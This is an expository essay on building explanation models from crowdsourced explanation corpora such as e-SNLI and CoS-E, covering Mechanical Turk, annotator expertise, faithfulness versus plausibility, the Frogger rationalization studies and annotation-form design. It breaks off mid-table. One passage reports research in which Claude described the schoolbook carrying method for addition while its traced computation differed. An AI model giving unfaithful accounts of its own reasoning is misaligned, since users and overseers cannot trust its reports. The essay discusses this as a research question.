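# Training explanation models on crowdsourced explanations: data quality, annotator expertise and the limits of Mechanical Turk

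## Explanation corpora: what they contain and who writes them

Some machine-learning models explain their decisions in ordinary sentences, and many of them learned to do so from an explanation corpus, a dataset that pairs inputs and labels with explanations. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) presented one of the largest. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and a label for how they relate. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it neither establishes nor rules out the hypothesis. In one item labelled contradiction, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". A crowd worker who saw both sentences and the label wrote this explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."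 Crowd workers do small paid tasks through an online marketplace, usually without training in the subject.

e-SNLI has about 569,000 items of this kind, and Camburu and colleagues trained a neural network on them to produce a label and an explanation together. An encoder turns the two sentences into a list of numbers. A classifier reads those numbers and picks a label. A further component, the decoder, starts from the same numbers plus the label and writes an explanation word by word. Training lowers the total

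L_total = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

where L_label is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, L_explanation is large when the decoder gives the worker's own words a low probability, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. After half a million items the network can take a new pair of sentences and write roughly what a crowd worker would have written to justify the label. It has had no practice at describing how its classifier chose that label. Nothing in the formula compares the sentence with the classifier's calculation, and the workers knew nothing about the network. Hence the question that hangs over these corpora: when can text written by people who know nothing of a model's workings teach another model to report those workings?

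### Highlights, free text and structured explanations

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets for language tasks. A highlight is a part of the input marked as the evidence for a label. If a review calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and adds that the writer will not "waste any more words on it", marking the first phrase gives a sufficient highlight, because those two words alone support the label "negative". The highlight is not comprehensive, because a reader could still infer the label from the rest of the sentence. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) represents a highlight as a row of scores, one per word, usually 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked, so a program can compare two highlights directly.

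Highlights fail when the reason lies outside the text. In another e-SNLI item, a racing dog runs on a track in the premise and around its yard in the hypothesis. A worker can mark "track" and "yard" but cannot mark the fact that connects them. A free-text explanation, which is not limited to the words of the input, can state it: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." CoS-E, a corpus of multiple-choice commonsense questions, depends on free text for the same reason. For a question about what would not be true of a basketball with a hole in it, the right answer is "full of air", and the worker's explanation is that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that highlighting also fails when a label depends on something being absent, because nobody can mark the insults that a polite comment does not contain.

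Structured explanations are written in natural language but follow a set form. In WorldTree, a corpus of elementary-school science questions, each explanation is a chain of single-sentence facts, with an average of 6.3 facts per explanation. The facts are linked by words they share with each other and with the question and answer. In another design, workers can combine phrases from a question and its source passage with a short list of connecting expressions.

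Many papers use the term "rationale", but its meaning varies. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, found that authors use it for text highlighted by people, free-text comments and text highlighted by a model, so readers have to check how each paper uses the term.

### What researchers do with a corpus

The oldest use of explanation corpora is as extra supervision for the task itself. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, the dominant method for highlights adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each word, the penalty measures the distance between the human's score and a score for how heavily the model relied on that word. This pushes the model towards the evidence people marked and away from accidental patterns in the data. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which explanations cut the labelled data needed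 to a tenth of the original training set. However, Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compared the competing methods, so it is hard to tell which method is responsible for such gains. Work on this use continues, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses six datasets to test how well models learn from human highlights. For this purpose, an explanation has to identify what matters for the task but need not describe any model's reasoning.

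A corpus can also train an explanation model, which produces explanations of its own decisions or another model's. The target model is the one whose decisions or internal workings need explaining. The e-SNLI network is both the explanation model and the target model. The two can also be separate, as when one model explains in words the moves of another that plays a game.

The remaining use in Wiegreffe and Marasović's list is judging the explanations that models produce. The more a model's highlight overlaps with a person's, the better it scores. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing explanation methods, scores highlights this way on film reviews, e-SNLI and HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts in which crowd workers marked the hateful or offensive parts. Human highlights can be a flawed standard, however. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision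 for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) notes that e-SNLI's instructions led workers to leave out words common to both sentences, which makes some of the highlights unconvincing. A model that marks those words will lose points.

Since the 2021 review, explanations have also become common in prompts. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added explanations to the worked examples that a language model reads before it answers. On benchmarks that had human explanations, explanations written by another language model were often about as helpful. Dhaini and colleagues measured helpfulness by the accuracy of the answers, which again leaves open whether an explanation is true of the model that gives it.

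Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation as support for a decision, while faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what produced the target model's decision. Wiegreffe and Marasović observe that researchers use human highlights to measure only plausibility. A person's marks on a text can't be used to measure faithfulness because they carry no information about a particular model's computation.

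An explanation can be plausible and still unfaithful to how the answer was produced. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how the language model Claude adds 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another determining its last digit. Asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to work out for itself how to do the arithmetic. This is a conjecture, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. If the conjecture is right, the same thing should happen to any explanation model trained only on crowd workers' explanations of the right answer.

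### How Mechanical Turk worked

Much of the crowdsourced text, including e-SNLI, came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Mechanical Turk is the named source for 13 of the 17 crowdsourced datasets in the list that Utrecht University hosts for the survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues.

Customers, called requesters, could be companies, organisations or single researchers. They divided a project into human intelligence tasks, or HITs, each a self-contained piece of work. Amazon's example is naming the colour of a car in a photo. Workers browsed a list that showed each task's title, description, reward and time limit, and accepted the ones they wanted. If the requester asked for several answers to one HIT, each worker's copy counted as a separate assignment.

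Workers were paid only if the requester approved their work. According to an earlier version of Amazon's *FAQs*, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject a submission, and could reject it as wrong, incomplete or contrary to the instructions. Amazon took no part in that decision, but a worker who disagreed could write to the requester. The requester also set the reward. Amazon charged a fee of 20% of the reward, according to its *Pricing*, plus another 20% for HITs with ten or more assignments, with a minimum fee of one cent per assignment. A researcher who offered ten cents for an explanation and wanted three per item would have paid 36 cents an item. Typical rewards were lower, at a few cents a task, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. Paying by the item encourages short answers, and Camburu and colleagues blamed that incentive for many entailment explanations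 that gave only one of the required reasons.

Requesters mostly chose workers by their record. A worker's approval rate was the percentage of their submitted assignments that requesters had approved. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement*, anyone with fewer than 100 submitted assignments counted as 100%, so a requester who demanded 95% let in every newcomer unless the HIT also demanded a minimum number of approved tasks. Amazon's documentation was inconsistent about what the rate covered, because *Selecting eligible workers* describes it as the rate at which the requester posting the task had approved that worker. Some requesters also rejected whole batches when the results disappointed them, which lowered the scores of careful and careless workers alike, as Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi (2021) complain in *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs*.

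Requesters could pay an additional fee to restrict a task to workers with the Masters qualification. Workers could not apply for it. Amazon awarded it using statistical models that considered approval rates, time on the marketplace and the variety of work done, and withdrew it if performance slipped. A high approval rate or a Masters qualification showed that earlier requesters had been satisfied, mostly with other kinds of task. Neither measured knowledge of medicine, law or neural networks. A requester who needed workers with such knowledge had to write a qualification test.

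### Who wrote the corpora

The fullest survey of explanation datasets dates from 2021, when Wiegreffe and Marasović identified 65 datasets and recorded how each team had collected its explanations. The following counts group their entries by who wrote the explanations.

| Who produced the explanations | Highlights | Free text | Structured | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers only | 15 | 15 | 5 | 35 |
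| Crowd workers together with authors or automatic extraction | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Experts (one set partly automatic) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Students or the papers' authors | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Automatic collection only | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 24 | 27 | 14 | 65 |

Crowd workers contributed to 47 of the 65 datasets (72%) and were the only source for 54%. The total is slightly inflated because e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E are counted twice, under highlights and under free text. The imbalance is far greater when measured by inputs instead of datasets. Free-text datasets written only by crowd workers cover about 1.1 million inputs, half of them in e-SNLI, while those written by students and authors cover about 2,600.

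Experts annotated the material that required expertise. They marked the evidence in a set of 995 fact-checking claims, picked out the relevant paragraphs in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, and built chains of facts for 5,100 science questions in WorldTree's second version. None of the 27 free-text entries lists experts as its writers. This matters less for the tasks in question, since most adults can explain why a basketball with a hole will not stay full of air, but it matters more for training an explanation model for a hospital or a court. Expertise of this sort would not have closed the gap between plausibility and faithfulness, because the experts, like the crowd, were explaining why a label was right.

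A later survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues covers literature up to 2023 but is mainly limited to tasks that classify a single text, which excludes e-SNLI. Of the 43 entries in its table, crowd workers produced 23, domain experts 11, and others, such as students or authors, 9. The experts' share is about a quarter, compared with a ninth in the 2021 review, partly because the survey's scope includes several medical and legal collections. Three of the 11 expert sets include free text, so specialists do write explanations when asked. The online list from Utrecht University adds a small example from outside text classification, in which doctors explained 240 lung images in sentences.

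No newer total of the same breadth has replaced the 2021 figure. The review's companion website, ExNLP Datasets, accepts additions but publishes no running count, and Dhaini and colleagues still cited it as the extensive review in August 2026. The older corpora remain in use. The 2025 survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* names eight benchmark datasets, including e-SNLI, CoS-E, WorldTree and HateXplain.

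Any census of this kind also lacks whatever its source papers leave out. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks, not only those involving explanations, from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often stated how researchers had recruited annotators and what expertise the annotators had, but often omitted training, language proficiency and pay. An entry marked "crowd" may therefore refer to workers who practised the task with feedback or to workers who read one paragraph of instructions.

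Some of the human work has moved from writing explanations to grading them. For *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), graduates with extensive knowledge of language processing scored and compared model-generated explanations. The researchers chose graduates over anonymous crowd workers, whom they judged unable to do the job well.

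## Deciding what the explanations should explain

A team has to decide what the annotators will explain before it writes instructions or recruits anyone. The question "Why is this review positive?" can be about four different things, and an annotator needs different information for each.

### Four objects of explanation

Suppose a review reads "A fun film with a superb cast. 7/10" and a classifier labels it positive.

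An annotator may explain the correct label, for example by giving reasons why a review is positive. The annotator needs only the review, the label and a knowledge of English, and no model has to exist yet. e-SNLI contains explanations of this kind, as do most corpora written by crowd workers.

An annotator may instead explain what made them pick a label. An honest explanation of this kind can differ from the best argument for the label, because an annotator in a hurry may have looked only at the review's 7/10 rating.

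Annotators may also be asked to explain a target model's output. They see the label a classifier gave a review and have to explain why the classifier chose it, even if the label is wrong. An annotator who sees only the review and the label has to guess, and will probably give the reasons that would have persuaded a person.

Researchers can also show annotators evidence of what happens inside the target model, such as inputs that strongly activate one part of it, and ask for a description in words. Crowd workers have described individual neurons this way.

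Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, says that a justification explains why a decision is good but is not necessarily meant to describe the process that led to it. Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, give "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" as an example of a justification, whereas an introspective explanation would mention that filter 2 of the network has a high activation. They chose to generate justifications, which they thought more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

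Hendricks and colleagues had no explanations to train their network on, so they used descriptions that an earlier project had collected, five sentences for each of 11,788 bird photographs. To make the network produce justifications instead, they gave it the predicted species along with the picture and rewarded it for sentences from which a second network could identify the species. This reward favours features that distinguish one species from another, whether or not the species classifier used them.

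*Attentive Explanations* (2016) introduced two datasets of human explanations, which the bird data lacked. One is for recognising activities and the other for answering questions about images. The paper uses human justifications as the ground truth for systems that justify their outputs, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes those justifications as ground truth about how a model reached its output.

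Whichever object a team chooses to explain, the question it asks annotators also needs to name an alternative answer. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) gives the example of a question about where to find a clean pillowcase that is not in use, to which the answer is the drawer. The reason for choosing the drawer over the bed is that the pillowcase is not in use, while the reason for choosing it over the laundry hamper is that the pillowcase is clean. Ross and colleagues note that free-text corpora could have been collected by asking annotators "why this instead of that", but that the benchmarks of the time, including e-SNLI, were not. Annotators had to imagine the alternative for themselves.

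### Why the text carries no information about the target

When a text generator learns from human explanations, its output may well be plausible, but nothing guarantees that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, state this as a plain consequence of the method. The argument behind it has five premises:

1. The annotators see an input and a label, and nothing else that depends on the target model.
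2. What they write depends on the input, the label and the annotators themselves: their knowledge, their effort, how they read the instructions.
3. So if researchers swapped the target for another model that gives the same labels to the same inputs, the annotators would write the same text.
4. Two models can give the same labels and arrive at them in different ways.
5. A faithful explanation of one of those models can then be false of the other.

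It follows that the corpus gives an explanation model no means of learning which of the two accounts is true of its target. In symbols, let x be the input, y the label, e the explanation and M the target model. Then

P(e | x, y, M) = P(e | x, y)

for every target M that the annotators might have been explaining. Once the input and label are fixed, the identity of the target makes no difference to the text, and so nobody can work back from the text to the target.

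For example, one imaginary film-review classifier uses sentiment words and ignores numbers, while another uses only a star rating that the reviewer left in the text. In the researchers' collection of reviews, the words and the ratings always agree.

| Review | What the word classifier uses | What the rating classifier uses | Label from both | A worker's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fun film with a superb cast. 7/10 | "fun", "superb" | 7/10 | Positive | The writer enjoyed the film and praises the actors. |
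| Dull from start to finish. 2/10 | "dull" | 2/10 | Negative | The writer was bored throughout. |

Two teams, one collecting explanations for the word classifier and the other for the rating classifier, will end up with the same corpus. If the workers wrote that the reviewer praised the cast, an explanation model trained on that corpus will give this reason for both classifiers, though it is roughly true of the word classifier and entirely false of the rating classifier. If they had written "the reviewer gave it 7 out of 10", the explanation would have been false of the word classifier instead.

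Giving the explanation model the target's activations, the numbers computed inside the target, does not help much because training still rewards matching the worker's sentence. For the first review, training pushes the explanation model to produce the same words from the rating classifier's activations as from the word classifier's.

Ross and colleagues found a real classifier that behaved much like the rating classifier. It labelled IMDB film reviews with 95.9% accuracy, and they tested it with a program that searches for a small edit to an input that changes a model's output. One review called its film fun and the acting outstanding, and ended with 7/10. When the program changed 7/10 to 4/10 and left all the praise in place, the output switched to negative. Ross and colleagues then took 902 reviews for which editing at most 5% of the words was enough to change the output, and identified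 which words the program changed more often than their frequency would predict. To make a review negative, it tended to remove 10/10, 8/10 and 7/10 and add words such as "awful" and "disappointed". The classifier therefore did respond to sentiment words, but Ross and colleagues concluded that it may ignore the rest of a review that contains a score.

A worker who saw only the edited review and the label "negative" would have to find a reason for the label. They might point to the review's remark that the film spends little time on each character, which would be a sensible explanation but have nothing to do with the switch.

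The premise that different workings can produce the same labels conflicts with one of the field's working assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg list, without defending it, the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If it were true, a model's outputs would be enough to establish how it works, and the film-review example would be impossible.

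*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) provides evidence against it. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in e-SNLI. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test items, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using the grammar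 of the sentences, and the failures as relying on something like a bag of words, which ignores word order.

These copies do make different predictions on the swapped sentences, as a defender of the assumption can point out, but that is little help to anyone building a corpus, because a corpus contains a limited number of inputs. All 100 copies gave the correct label on 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary items. If crowd workers explained those labels, the resulting corpus would suit every copy equally well or badly.

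Despite this argument, explanations learned from crowd workers may be accurate, because the target may happen to rely on the same things that people mention. Checking this requires testing the explanations' faithfulness on the target itself. The argument no longer applies once annotators see something that varies with how the target works. If the workers could change 7/10 to 4/10 and watch the label flip, the rating classifier's corpus would begin to differ from the word classifier's.

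Showing annotators the target model's mistakes is a smaller step in the same direction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation method should handle wrong predictions as well as right ones, but an explanation model trained only on explanations of correct labels gets no practice with wrong ones. Annotators who read hundreds of a model's errors may also notice a pattern. However, two models with the same errors would still receive the same explanations, even if they made those errors for different reasons.

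### Task expertise and model expertise

Annotators who are better qualified in a subject such as medicine or law have more task expertise, which is knowledge of the subject matter that a model labels. But explaining a model's outputs requires model expertise, which is knowledge of how that particular model reaches them.

If a classifier labels a lung image "pneumonia", a doctor can say whether the label is right and explain why features of the image, such as a shadow, support it. The classifier may have used the shadow, or a mark left by the type of scanner that the hospital keeps for its sickest patients. Medical training does not help to determine which one it used, and a doctor who has no reason to think about scanners will describe the shadow.

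A linguist explaining the label for the sentences about the doctor and the lawyer is in the same position. The linguist can correctly explain that the inference fails because exchanging the subject and object of "visit" changes who visited whom. That explanation is a fair description of a copy of BERT that uses grammar but a poor one of a copy that ignores word order, and the linguist can't tell which copy produced the correct label.

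Knowing about machine learning does not make someone an expert on a particular model either. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of a model and knew the architecture, training data and training procedure, which were the same for every copy, but they found out which copies could handle swapped sentences by testing them. Model expertise therefore has to come from evidence about the individual trained model, and it may not apply even to another copy trained the same way.

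Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model would not need the explanation. They argue that people cannot supply training data for faithfulness for similar reasons. This is right for annotators who see only inputs and labels, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Ross and colleagues did not fully understand their film-review classifier, but they learned something true about it from their experiments that they could have written down in a sentence.

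Their study also allows a rough comparison between what people think matters to a label and what matters to a model. For 76 reviews, they had both human edits meant to change the review's true sentiment and program edits meant to change the classifier's output. The edits were of similar size, but on average the program changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This suggests that asking people where the sentiment lies is an unreliable way to find out what the classifier responds to. Ross and colleagues caution, however, that a review can have several good edits, so the figure does not show that people were wrong about the classifier in the other 70%.

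### The Frogger studies

*Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) used the arcade game Frogger to collect explanations of a series of decisions. The player moves a frog across a busy road and then over a river on floating logs. Twelve people thought aloud as they played, producing 225 pairs of a move and an explanation. The team turned these pairs into rules for generating artificial sentences, then trained a network to produce a suitable sentence for each situation. The network matched the right rule in 69% to 80% of cases, depending on the map, compared with at most 20% for always choosing the most common rule. The team called the method rationalization, which means explaining a machine's behaviour as if it were a person's.

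For the larger study, reported in *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the artificial sentences. They recruited 60 players through TurkPrime, which Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, describe as a wrapper over Mechanical Turk. After a tutorial, each person played a version of the game that paused for ten seconds after every move and turned on the microphone. The player said why they had made the move, and software transcribed the speech into text they could correct. Players could reuse an explanation when they repeated a move, and at the end they could replay the game and revise their explanations. The task took about 36 minutes on average and yielded over 2,000 explanations, which the researchers used without any cleaning of their own.

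These players explained their own choices. The network trained on their explanations was an encoder-decoder, a design also used for e-SNLI and machine translation. Ehsan and colleagues converted the game board into a string of symbols, one for each object on the grid, and added the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left. The decoder gave more weight to some parts of this string than to others as it wrote each word. They call the resulting free-text explanations "rationales".

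The researchers trained two versions of the network. The focused-view version received only the 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog. This matched their game-playing program, which needed only a limited window to play well. The complete-view version received the entire board, with a fifth of the squares blanked out at random during training to keep the network from learning accidental patterns.

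The two explanation networks generated different reasons for the same move to the right because they had received different inputs. The focused-view network's reason was that there were cars to the left and in front, while the complete-view network's was that a more central position leaves more time to react to cars from either side.

The team then recruited 128 people to rate the explanations, half for each version. Everyone watched five short videos, each showing one move with three explanations: the network's, one picked at random from the players' corpus, and one that three researchers had agreed was the best in the corpus for that move. Raters used a five-point scale to score how far each explanation gave them confidence in the character, sounded human, justified the move and helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did. The network's explanations scored significantly higher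 than the random ones on all four criteria, and the researchers' choices scored higher still.

In a further study, 65 new participants compared the two versions. They preferred the complete view by 48 to 15 for confidence in the agent. They also preferred it as the style they would want from a companion robot that had just made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). They liked its detail and apparent forethought, and one said it gave "a much better picture of why it is making those decisions".

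The study's design makes that remark awkward. Human players made the moves in the videos, and the researchers fed those moves into the network to obtain explanations. The raters were therefore judging explanations of an agent's behaviour when no artificial agent had chosen the moves. The complete-view network, which people preferred, was also less well placed than the other version to describe the playing program's decisions because, as Ehsan and Riedl later pointed out, it could use information about the game that the program does not consider.

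None of this contradicts the claims of Ehsan and colleagues, who define a rationale as an explanation that justifies an action according to how a human would think, and say that it need not reveal how the agent really decided. Their aim is communication, because people work together by giving each other plausible reasons, even when those reasons don't match what went on in their heads. A machine that did the same might be easier for non-experts to work with. The method is also quick enough to use during play. They recommend adding other kinds of explanation when someone needs a more accurate account.

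This is a fair defence of the study, and the ratings support it, since the explanations were intelligible and mostly suited the situation. But they may not support what people want to do with them. A participant who preferred the complete view for a robot's mistakes explained that "I could then fix a problem within that reasoning", which only works if the reasoning is the robot's. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) accept that generated rationales can suit their readers in style and level, but warn that a system's ability to produce a rationale doesn't guarantee that the rationale is accurate, and that lay users need to learn how far to trust it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in a more serious case given by Jacovi and Goldberg, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying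 explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a check for language models that explain human decisions, and it is useful here too. The check is whether a mere narrator, which learns the outcome and then writes a good reason for it, would have done as well. The Frogger network was such a narrator. It received the board and the move but no record of how the playing program had scored the alternatives, so the raters would have rated its explanations just as highly if something else had chosen the same moves.

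### What people can explain, and what they know of their own reasons

In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2022) questions an assumption made so far, that annotators can explain either the correct label or their own choice. Drawing on work in psychology, Tan argues that explaining often requires deeper understanding than predicting. Most people can predict that a car will start when they turn the ignition, but few can explain in detail why it does. Similarly, an annotator may label an item correctly without being able to give a good explanation of why the label is right.

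Even an easy task can produce poor explanations. In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis, that the bikers are on a stone road, repeats part of the premise. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is irrelevant to the hypothesis. Tan thinks some of these problems are unavoidable, because everyday explanations always leave out steps, and when an inference is obvious there may be little to write except the hypothesis again.

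How much annotators can explain also depends on the task. Tan separates emulation tasks, in which a model learns to imitate human judgement, from discovery tasks, in which the label comes from the world, such as whether a message became popular or a treatment worked. On discovery tasks, people may not be able to predict the label. Most explanation corpora deal with emulation, but Tan names Frogger as an exception because players often choose moves that are not the best available, though they can still explain them. People can also explain incorrect labels, so a fluent explanation is not good evidence that the label is right.

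If the explanations are meant to explain the annotator's own choice, a further problem is that people may not know why they chose. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Participants were sometimes unaware of something that had influenced them, or aware of it but unaware that it had any effect. Wang describes later experiments in which researchers secretly switched the outcome of people's choices, and some participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made. Tan cites work on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race.

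Critics have disputed this view from the start. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) called Nisbett and Wilson's review selective and argued that their own data could reflect participants' responses to cues about what the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson had also limited their claim by distinguishing reports of why something happened in the mind from reports of what a person was attending to or feeling. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* says that many sceptics forget this distinction. A Frogger player who says "I was watching the truck" is more likely to be right than one who says "I moved because of the truck".

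The most careful recent evidence is more favourable to self-reports. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or kitchen quality for a home. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and which shortcuts, if any, they had used. The average within-person correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

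Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes than about how much weight they had given each one. The standardised slope between their reports and the models' estimates was 0.52 to 0.74 for the weights, but 0.22 to 0.27 for the shortcuts. They also had considerable help, because they had just made a hundred similar choices and the researchers gave them the list of attributes and a scale for rating them. A crowd worker who explains a single label in a sentence has to think of the relevant factors unaided, so the figures from Morris and colleagues are probably closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary explanation corpus contains.

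## Writing the instructions and the annotation form

The annotation form can give some help to crowd workers who have to come up with reasons on their own. Its rules determine which words workers mark, how many reasons they give and which answers the requester rejects, and all of these rules affect the finished explanations. The e-SNLI form is worth examining in detail because its creators described most of its rules and checked the resulting explanations.

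### The e-SNLI form

Camburu and colleagues told workers to focus on the less obvious points of each sentence pair and to ignore anything the hypothesis repeated from the premise. Each explanation also had to make sense to someone who had not read the sentences. For instance, the researchers preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women".

Workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation using them. They had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words, with the same spelling, because requiring all of them might have led to ungrammatical sentences. The explanation also needed some words the worker had not highlighted, to connect the ones they had. In "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed", the connection is the use of hands, which neither sentence mentions.

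The remaining rules depended on the label.

| Label | Words to highlight | What the explanation had to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | At least one in the premise | Every part of the hypothesis that does not appear in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one in each sentence | At least one reason |
| Neutral | At least one in the hypothesis, none in the premise | At least one reason |

Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), explains the ban on premise words for neutral pairs. Workers tended to look for details of the premise that were missing from the hypothesis, instead of details of the hypothesis that the premise didn't establish. In one neutral pair, the premise describes a woman standing behind a child in a yellow plastic swing, and the hypothesis describes a young mother playing with her daughter. The hypothesis doesn't mention the yellow plastic, but that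 is irrelevant. The pair is neutral because nothing in the premise establishes that the woman is the child's mother.

Checks in the worker's browser enforced the highlighting rules and blocked any explanation that had fewer than three tokens (roughly, words) or copied one of the sentences. A program can check these things instantly, but not whether an explanation is true or relevant, so the irrelevant remark that spectators imply a bike competition got through.

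Some workers satisfied the checks by pasting both sentences into a formula, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]" for neutral pairs or "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, 56 of them according to Wiegreffe and Marasović, and searched the whole corpus for explanations with an edit distance below 10 from a filled-in template. Edit distance is the number of characters you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If the premise is "A man sleeps" and the hypothesis is "A man is tired", the answer "Just because a man sleeps does not mean he is tired" is seven changes away from the filled-in neutral template. The filter would catch this answer but let through "People also sleep when they are ill". Camburu and colleagues collected new explanations to replace the ones it caught, which made up 11%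 of the total.

A ten-character limit misses a copied sentence with a longer remark attached. *NILE* (2020), which introduced a model that labels and explains such pairs, therefore dropped every training explanation that contained the whole premise or hypothesis. This left about 532,000 training items.

The number of writers also matters, because a model can pick up the habits of a few prolific ones. In their preprint, Camburu and colleagues reported that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, which would total 5.4 million, about nine times the size of the corpus. The published paper corrects the average to 86, for a total of about 544,000. That is roughly right for a corpus with one explanation per training item and three for each of the rest. Wiegreffe and Marasović had quoted the figure of 860 as an example of a small pool of annotators. Their worry still has some basis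 after the correction, because the standard deviation is 403, nearly five times the average, so some workers must have written far more than 86 explanations.

### The audit of 1,000 explanations

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an entailment pair needed *n* arguments and the worker gave *k* of them, the explanation scored *k*/*n*. For neutral and contradiction pairs, one correct argument was enough for a score of 1. Template answers counted as incorrect.

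The error rate was 9.62% overall, with 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. A peer reviewer had asked Camburu and colleagues whether this was the share of explanations that scored below 1 or was calculated from the average score. It must come from the average, because 9.62% of 1,000 explanations is 96.2, and a count would be a whole number.

Camburu and colleagues attribute the high error rate on entailment pairs to the incentive to be brief and to the many hypotheses that were little more than a shortened premise, which workers repeated. In her thesis, Camburu concedes that such repetition is not strictly an error, because those pairs contain little to explain. The marking scheme also widened the gap in error rates between labels, because a worker who gave one argument out of two lost half a mark on an entailment pair but nothing on a contradiction pair.

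A better form could deal with both problems by listing the parts of the hypothesis that the premise does not repeat, with a box for each, and by letting workers report that the hypothesis only restates the premise.

The audit measured whether an explanation was a good argument for the correct label, and the thesis warns against confusing this with faithfulness.

### Seven wordings of one task

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested how much the wording of instructions affects annotators' highlights. They took 100 short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset and 100 questions from CoS-E, choosing items with a correct and unambiguous label. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each text with its label and marked every word 1 if it was important or 0 if it was not. Chiang and Lee used only workers who had done well on trial tasks, because they had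 found that a high approval rate did not guarantee careful work.

Four of the seven instructions were vague. They asked workers to mark the "words" or "parts" that "support" the label or are "critical for predicting" it. A fifth was more precise and told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the label. The last two used the "parts that support" wording and added four worked examples. The examples in one marked as few words as possible, and those in the other marked whole phrases, or spans.

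Chiang and Lee calculated the average length of the highlights as

l_avg = (1/N) · Σ (i_j / l_j)

where N is the number of annotations, i_j is the number of words marked in annotation j, and l_j is the number of words in the text. A worker who marks two words of a ten-word review contributes 0.2. They also calculated what share of the marked words were stop words, meaning very common words such as "the" and "is".

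| Instruction | Film reviews: words marked | Film reviews: stop words among them | CoS-E: words marked | CoS-E: stop words among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 32% | 17% |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 17% | 43% | 24% |
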